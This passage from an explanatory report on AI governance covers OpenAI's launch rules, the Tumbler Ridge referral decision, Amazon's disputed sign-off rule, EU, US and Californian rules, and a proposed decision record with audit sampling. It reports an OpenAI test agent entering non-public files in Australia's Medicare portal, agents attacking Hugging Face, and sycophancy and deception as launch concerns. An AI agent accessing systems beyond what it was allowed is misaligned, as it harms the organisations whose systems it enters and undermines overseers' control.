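OpenAI then changed its approval rules. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking the launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known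 limitations.

These rules give testers' doubts a formal place in the decision. They don't specify who gives the approval or how strong a doubt has to be, and OpenAI did not promise to record its reasons when it releases a model over a tester's objection. Without such a record, the company would struggle to learn which doubts deserve attention.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers considered whether the owner had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the owner, then 18, carried out a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died and at least 25 were wounded.

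O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, two days after a meeting with him and other ministers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting on the disagreement inside the company. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed the conversations. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. O'Leary's letter describes the human review but doesn't mention this debate.

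OpenAI has described its threshold for a referral in two slightly different ways. A spokeswoman told the Journal that it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The second version is narrower, because someone can be dangerous without describing a plan to a chatbot. O'Leary acknowledged this when she explained that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. She wrote that a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

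If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI's managers heard the concern and rejected it by applying a threshold, so there was no escalation gap. Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, stalled without an answer.

The case therefore shows that a concern could reach senior managers at OpenAI, but not how well they considered it. The public accounts don't establish whether the managers read the conversations or relied on a summary, whether anyone wrote down the reasons for refusing, or whether the staff who disagreed could appeal to anyone else. They also don't show that a referral would have prevented the shooting about eight months later. That would have depended on what the police found and what the law allowed them to do.

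OpenAI had reasons to set a high threshold for referring accounts to the police, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and 10 of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. Reviewers might refer 2 of those 10 and 20 of the others under a strict rule, or 7 of the 10 and 1,000 of the others under a looser one. The looser rule would identify five more attackers, but it would also send the police private conversations from 980 more people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of whom were probably writing fiction. Reasonable people could disagree about which rule is better, but if a company records its reasons, others can at least challenge them.

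O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so the company may already have been using them when the shooting happened. The June decision would then have been out of date under OpenAI's own rules. She did not say whether anyone had rechecked accounts banned under the old criteria. Rechecking just the cases that staff had disputed would have been a modest task. If OpenAI had no procedure for doing so, that was also a gap in its process.

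The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban, but the company learned of the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

O'Leary promised to improve this detection system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and periodically review the automated system's thresholds. Mental health and behavioural experts were already helping to assess difficult cases. These changes may improve decisions about which accounts to refer, but none covers what should happen when reviewers and senior managers disagree.

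### The late notice to Australia

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Services Australia, the government agency that operates the portal, learned of the incident 83 days later.

The delay is unusually well documented because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. The table follows the reconstruction in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

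| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the report is right, and their security chief alerts other technology executives |
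| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | Nine days after the email, word has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator |

OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing old training and testing runs, after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

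Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had not gone to ministers because staff thought of the incident as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon conceded that neither reason was good enough.

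Services Australia could have helped OpenAI establish the facts from the agency's own systems, and it had more to lose from the delay. The weakness in its website was still there when its staff tested for it in September, so OpenAI had known about it for about a month while the agency had not. OpenAI's wish for more facts is understandable, because its staff were searching through billions of runs and reporting every suspicion immediately would have caused some false alarms. The company has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

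OpenAI also sent its email to a public address for security tips, which is a reasonable place to report a software flaw, and described a "security vulnerability". Agency staff treated it as one and checked whether the flaw was real before telling many people. But OpenAI had also written that its model found the flaw and read files on the server, so a reader could have recognised that an AI company's agent had entered a government system. Ministers needed to know that as well as technicians, but the news took another eight days after the email was first read to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for the first month of delay, and the agency for most of those eight days.

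The main failure was the lack of a process for disclosure. No one at OpenAI is known to have argued against telling Australia, and the security team had documented the concern. Kwon told the committee that the company had been trying to work out a standard for voluntary disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The internal record from August was useful evidence afterwards, but it apparently set no deadline for contacting the agency.

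OpenAI may also have missed an easier opportunity to raise the incident. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident by then.

OpenAI says it now notifies those affected immediately, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened. It has also added alarms that go off during training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. One quick notice, given during a parliamentary inquiry, is encouraging but weak evidence that the new approach works. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according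 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

The Australian government carried out its own rapid review. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers accepted Kwon's explanation, or how they judged the nine days the government took to inform its own senior officials. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations include considering a deadline for companies to report such incidents but impose no duty yet.

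Australia still depends largely on companies to report on themselves. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The parliamentary committee wants independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert could have seen the August record without waiting for OpenAI to decide whom to tell.

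### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note at Amazon required senior staff to sign off on changes made with AI help. Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one incident had involved AI.

The two accounts may be less contradictory than they seem. A briefing note can describe a proposal, or a rule for one team, that never becomes company policy. The number of incidents involving AI also depends on what counts as involvement. An engineer may deploy AI-written code, or she may write the code herself on an AI tool's bad advice, and people could honestly disagree about whether the second case counts.

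This evidence isn't enough to classify Amazon's case. If the newspaper was right, Amazon had found that it lacked a process and was trying to add one. If Amazon was right that there was no new rule, the public record doesn't show whether the company needed one.

A rule of this kind would be hard to enforce without good records. Senior staff can review AI-assisted changes only if they know which ones they are, and, as with the notes in veterans' charts, code pasted from an AI tool may look just like code an engineer typed. The reviewers would also need time to read the code, or their signatures would provide little more assurance than the final sign-off on Boeing's rivet job.

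### Surveys of bypassed governance

Four cases at two large companies can't show how often staff elsewhere skip an approval or ignore an objection. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, and Sapio Research, a market research company, have run broader surveys about bypassed AI governance. EY sells advice on managing AI risks, and Sapio conducts research for paying clients. These commercial interests can influence which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, though they don't make the figures wrong.

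Self-reports are a weak measure of bypassing. Managers can report only the bypasses they know about, and the staff responsible have a reason not to report them. Respondents may also interpret the question differently. One may think of a colleague who pasted a paragraph into an unapproved chatbot, and another of a product that went on sale without a risk review.

Readers can also easily mistake the share of people who report a bypass for the share of decisions that bypass the rules. Suppose half of the managers in a survey know of one bypass in the past year, and each of them oversees 20 approvals a year. The survey result would be 50%, but only one approval in 40 would have bypassed the rules. Researchers could get a better estimate by randomly sampling releases and looking for the approvals and promised checks behind each one, much as Slight and colleagues did with overridden alerts.

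## Which rules and working practices close these gaps?

Current rules on AI vary in whether they require a log of system events, a recorded reason for each decision, or a named person who must carry out checks. In the sepsis case, a log would show that the threshold went from 60 to 75 on a Monday morning, and a recorded reason would show why the hospital accepted the change although the clinical lead was uneasy. The weekly check would still need a named person who had to do it. An organisation could comply with most current rules and still lose the clinical lead's condition.

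### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A sepsis tool that counts as a medical device would probably get the later date.

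From then on, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, the log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

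The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system safely. It does not require them to record why they did so. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This is the only case in which the EU AI Act links a log entry to particular people, and even here it doesn't require them to record their reasons.

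The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system ("deployers" in the Act) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This is close to a good escalation rule because it sets a safe default, but the duty falls on the organisation as a whole. In the sepsis example, the digital team and the ward belong to the same deployer, so each could still leave the matter to the other.

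Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months could lose the entry for the threshold change around the time its reviewer started asking about the late antibiotics. Some faults also go on much longer than six months, such as the amiodarone fault in Boston, which lasted more than three years.

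The requirement that overseers have authority may prove to be the most useful part of Article 26. In 2020, the UK exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An overseer without that power would not meet the requirement.

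Many organisations may not get that far. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, and few have a written, approved decision on whether their system is high-risk. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who looks for missed sepsis cases on a Friday. The article's claims are a practitioner's impression, not a count, but they are plausible.

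The Act sets stricter deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Suppliers must report an incident as soon as they establish a likely causal link with their system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (activeMind.legal's *Article 73*). The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*. The clinical lead's worry would not have triggered any of these deadlines, because nobody had yet come to harm.

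It is also unclear what the reporting duty currently covers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the duty's starting date as 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system start later, so the duty may have little effect until then. Systems in use before the high-risk rules apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards (Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). An organisation that keeps no record of changes will have trouble showing that it still qualifies for the exemption.

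Most of these articles deal with what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output. Moving a threshold belongs to their "systemic" layer, where people recalibrate or redesign the system. The Act regulates that layer for suppliers, requiring written procedures for managing modifications and a framework that sets out staff responsibilities. A hospital that moves a threshold within the range its supplier allows is normally only a deployer, so those duties don't apply to it.

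### Developers of the largest models

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to define, at every level of the organisation, who is responsible for managing each systemic risk, who oversees that work and who provides independent assurance. For each model, they must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, how they decided to go ahead, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning.

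That last item is rare and valuable because it makes a company state in advance what would make its approval out of date. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code also covers only large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. If it had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to explain its decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update only if sycophancy counted as a large-scale danger, which is doubtful.

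California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. This duty to record a reason applies to policy changes, not individual releases. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

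California also regulates what happens to a warning inside the company. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported it and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Monthly updates make it easier to notice when a warning goes unanswered, which would have helped someone like Bert Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, who waited more than a year for an instruction to go out. But the law doesn't say who must decide what to do about the danger.

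The channel also covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

### Medical devices and hospitals

A supplier normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to an approved medical device. Since late 2022, Congress has let the agency approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe each planned change, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the supplier can make those changes without a new application.

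Suppose the sepsis tool's supplier has a plan that allows retraining as long as the new version still catches at least 85% of cases in a fixed test set. Under the plan, a version that catches 87% can be released, but one that catches 82% can't, however good it looks otherwise. People set that threshold when nobody was under pressure to release anything, and the test result determines whether the approval still applies.

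The plan binds the supplier, but it does not require the hospital to explain why it chose a threshold of 75 rather than 60, or to name anyone to look for missed cases. Updates may come with a notice, but someone at the hospital still has to read it and work out whether the local threshold makes sense for the new version.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance for hospitals in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The recommendations include a formal governance structure, monitoring after a tool goes into use, staff training and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. Monitoring could cover the weekly sepsis check. But the guidance is voluntary, and having a committee oversee all of a hospital's AI tools does not assign an escalation owner to a specific condition on one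 tool. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification, which could be more specific about records.

### Overrides in US bank guidance

For years, US banks had the clearest official advice on overrides. In guidance issued in 2011 and also published by the FDIC (2024), the Federal Reserve told banks to examine why staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, and to track how those overrides turned out. A model probably needed work if staff overrode it often or if their overrides consistently improved the results. For medication alerts, researchers had to compare overrides with outcomes by hand.

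Under the same guidance, banks were expected to log every change to a model's code and allow only approved staff to make changes. Model reviewers were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't mention overrides. It describes naming the people responsible for key activities as sound practice, and notes that documentation can help banks track recommendations, responses and exceptions. A bank might count overrides as exceptions, but it doesn't have to. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

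The change responded to a legitimate complaint that the 2011 guidance was too prescriptive. Many people in the industry held this view, and examiners had long treated the guidance as if it were law, according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*. Still, the guidance's single paragraph on overrides was among its most useful parts, because it treated overrides as information about the model and not just as lapses by staff.

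The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to ask for information about how banks use them. Until the regulators issue further guidance, a bank that uses an AI agent has to choose its own controls.

The table compares what each set of rules asks for.

| Rules | Log of system events | Reason for a human decision | Named person to act |
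|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for at least six months | No | Assigned overseers, but no owner for each concern |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Not its focus | Yes, for releasing a model | Responsibility for each systemic risk |
| FDA change plans | Test results for each planned change | Only in advance, for the plan | No |
| Joint Commission guidance (voluntary) | Monitoring of tools in use | No | A governance structure |
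| US bank guidance, 2011 | Yes, for code changes | Yes, for overrides | People with authority to take findings higher |
| US bank guidance, 2026 (not enforceable) | No | Not specifically | Suggested |
| California law | No | Yes, for changes to the safety framework | No |

### A decision record for the sepsis threshold

None of these rules would have made the invented hospital write down the clinical lead's condition and make someone responsible for it. The hospital could have done both with a short record. The version below has eight fields, with invented entries, and shows what each field would have prevented.

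| Field | Entry | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration before and after | Model version 3.2. Alert threshold 60, now 75. No other change. | The successor not knowing which value to restore |
| Objection | Clinical lead: some patients who score 60 to 75 have sepsis, and the ward will no longer get an alert for them. | The approval hiding the reason for concern |
| Decision and reason | Approved by the clinical lead, because false alarms are distracting nurses from real ones. | A reviewer being unable to tell an accepted risk from an overlooked one |
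| Condition | Each week, review every patient who scored 60 to 75 and was later diagnosed with sepsis. | The manager ticking "approved" and dropping the check |
| Owner and deputy | The ward's sepsis nurse. If she has not signed by noon on Friday, the deputy ward manager. | The digital team and the ward each leaving it to the other |
| Deadline | Fridays at 5 p.m., starting this week. The clinical lead decides after 12 weeks whether to continue. | The check having no start date |
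| If the deadline passes | The threshold returns to 60. | Weeks without a check going unnoticed |
| What reopens the approval | A new model version, a change to the test results the score uses, use on another ward, or two missed cases in a month. | The approval outliving the system it described |

The first three entries are mainly evidence for later readers. The others have to trigger action, so filing them is not enough. The change form should require a named owner before it accepts a new threshold. Saving the form should add the check to the nurse's work list. The return to 60 should be scheduled in advance so that it happens even if everyone forgets about it, and a completed check should postpone it by a week.

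The nurse should record how many patients she reviewed and how many the tool missed, such as "14 reviewed, 1 missed", because a tick is easier to enter without doing the review. She also needs the authority to restore the old threshold herself. Otherwise, when she finds a missed case, she may still have to persuade the digital team that it matters.

Some of the record's fields would have helped in other cases, such as a deadline and a default outcome for Dunn's warning at Babcock & Wilcox, or a condition on pump A's permit on Piper Alpha. But a record can't help if nobody creates one, as happened with Boeing's door plug, or if staff can skip the form, as someone at xAI skipped the review of Grok's instructions.

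### Starting the audit from the system

Auditing a sample of decision records can show whether those records are complete, but not whether some decisions were never recorded. After the accident, Boeing's search for opened door plugs had the same limit.

The audit has to start from the changes themselves. The hospital could save a copy of the tool's settings every night and compare it with the previous night's to get a list of changes that doesn't depend on anyone reporting them. An auditor would then draw a random sample from the list and look for the record of each change. The researchers in Boston did something similar with old backup tapes.

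The sample doesn't need to be large. Suppose 5% of changes have no record. The chance that a randomly chosen change does have one is 0.95, and the chance that all *n* changes in a sample have one is 0.95^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing record is therefore

1 − 0.95^*n*.

For 59 changes, 0.95^59 is about 0.048, so the chance is about 95%. To find the sample size for any other rate *p* of missing records, solve (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives

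*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of changes without a record | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the list of changes is much longer than the sample. If the hospital made only 100 changes in a year and five lack a record, a sample of 45 is enough.

A clean sample doesn't prove that every change has a record. If the auditor checks 59 changes and finds a record for each, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all changes lack one, but a rate of 2% could easily produce the same result. If three of the 59 have no record, the best estimate is 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the hospital has something to fix.

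For changes that have a record, the auditor should check whether someone met the condition, as Slight and colleagues did for the tests that prescribers had promised. If a hospital found a record for every change but a completed check for only a third of them, it would have solved its documentation problem, but most of the checks would still be missing.

The list of changes has gaps too. Comparing nightly copies misses a setting that someone changes at 10 a.m. and restores at 4 p.m. It also misses a change inside the supplier's model if the version name stays the same, which is one reason to rerun test cases as well. The auditor would have to look at where the alerts came from to spot a tool in use on a new kind of ward.

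Random sampling is as likely to miss a changed threshold as a changed font, so the hospital may want to check every change to a threshold, model version or permission and sample only the rest.

### What records and approvals cost

Busy people may fill in extra fields without thinking, as the reasons given for overriding drug alerts showed. A digital team that must record objections for every change will soon type "none" by habit. The hospital could require the full record only when someone has objected, attached a condition or changed something that affects who gets an alert, and accept a one-line entry for everything else. Whoever proposes a change would still have a reason to report that nobody objected, but the audit can check this by asking the people who were consulted.

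A committee can also receive too many approval requests to read. Suppose a hospital makes 200 changes a month and a committee spends ten minutes on each, or more than 33 hours in total. The committee will probably start approving changes in bulk. If only 20 changes go to the committee, it needs just over three hours.

People who oversee AI seem to dislike checking every output and to doubt that doing so works. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for. The workshops were small and artificial,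 and Faas and colleagues were studying how overseers experience the work, not how many errors they catch. But a committee with 200 changes to approve faces much the same problem.

Lawyers may also object that if a patient sues, a written note that the clinical lead foresaw missed cases could become the most damaging document in the case. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps some safety analysis confidential when a hospital prepares it for an outside patient safety organisation, but it doesn't protect ordinary records such as patients' charts. A record that staff need to run the tool would probably count as ordinary.

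This fear could make people raise objections only by phone, which would bring back the original problem. Keeping objections off paper offers less protection than it seems to, since the clinical lead can be asked under oath what she said. A note showing that the hospital weighed the risk, set a weekly check and carried it out also helps the defence. A note recording the condition would hurt the defence most if twelve weeks then passed without a check. Hospitals should take that as a reason to do the checks, but some will conclude that they shouldn't write the condition down. I know of no easy answer beyond having senior managers insist on written records and defend the people who write them honestly.

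If the sepsis tool suddenly stops alerting for half the ward, nobody should have to fill in a form before lowering the threshold. Banks face a similar problem when they urgently need a model that nobody has validated yet. In its revised guidance, the Federal Reserve sensibly suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital could let the person on duty change the threshold at once, write one line about it and complete the record by the next day. The change would expire after three days unless someone with authority approved it.

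Staff may also use an emergency route just to avoid the normal process, so the hospital should count how often they use it. If a quarter of all changes go through the emergency route, either the tool has serious problems or the normal process is too slow.

### Tested and untested practices

Structured handover has the best evidence on outcomes of the practices that apply here, because the I-PASS studies counted errors and harm to patients. Trials of typed justifications visible to colleagues measured what doctors prescribed or ordered, with mixed results. In Houston, missed follow-up fell sharply after test results were sent to a clinician who could act on them, though the study had no randomised comparison. Monitoring the number of alerts has uncovered real faults, but nobody has shown how much harm it prevents.

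The legal requirements, the decision record, the deputy, the automatic return to a safe setting and the random-sample audit are all based on reasoning from accidents and from studies of related problems. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A complete set of logs would satisfy an inspector but would not by itself meet that standard. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective.

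A hospital group could test the record form fairly cheaply by introducing it on a few wards at a time, in random order, while auditors sample changes on every ward throughout. Harm from missed checks is probably too rare to measure in one hospital group, but the auditors could measure the share of agreed conditions that staff carry out. If that share did not rise on wards after they adopted the form, the group could drop it.
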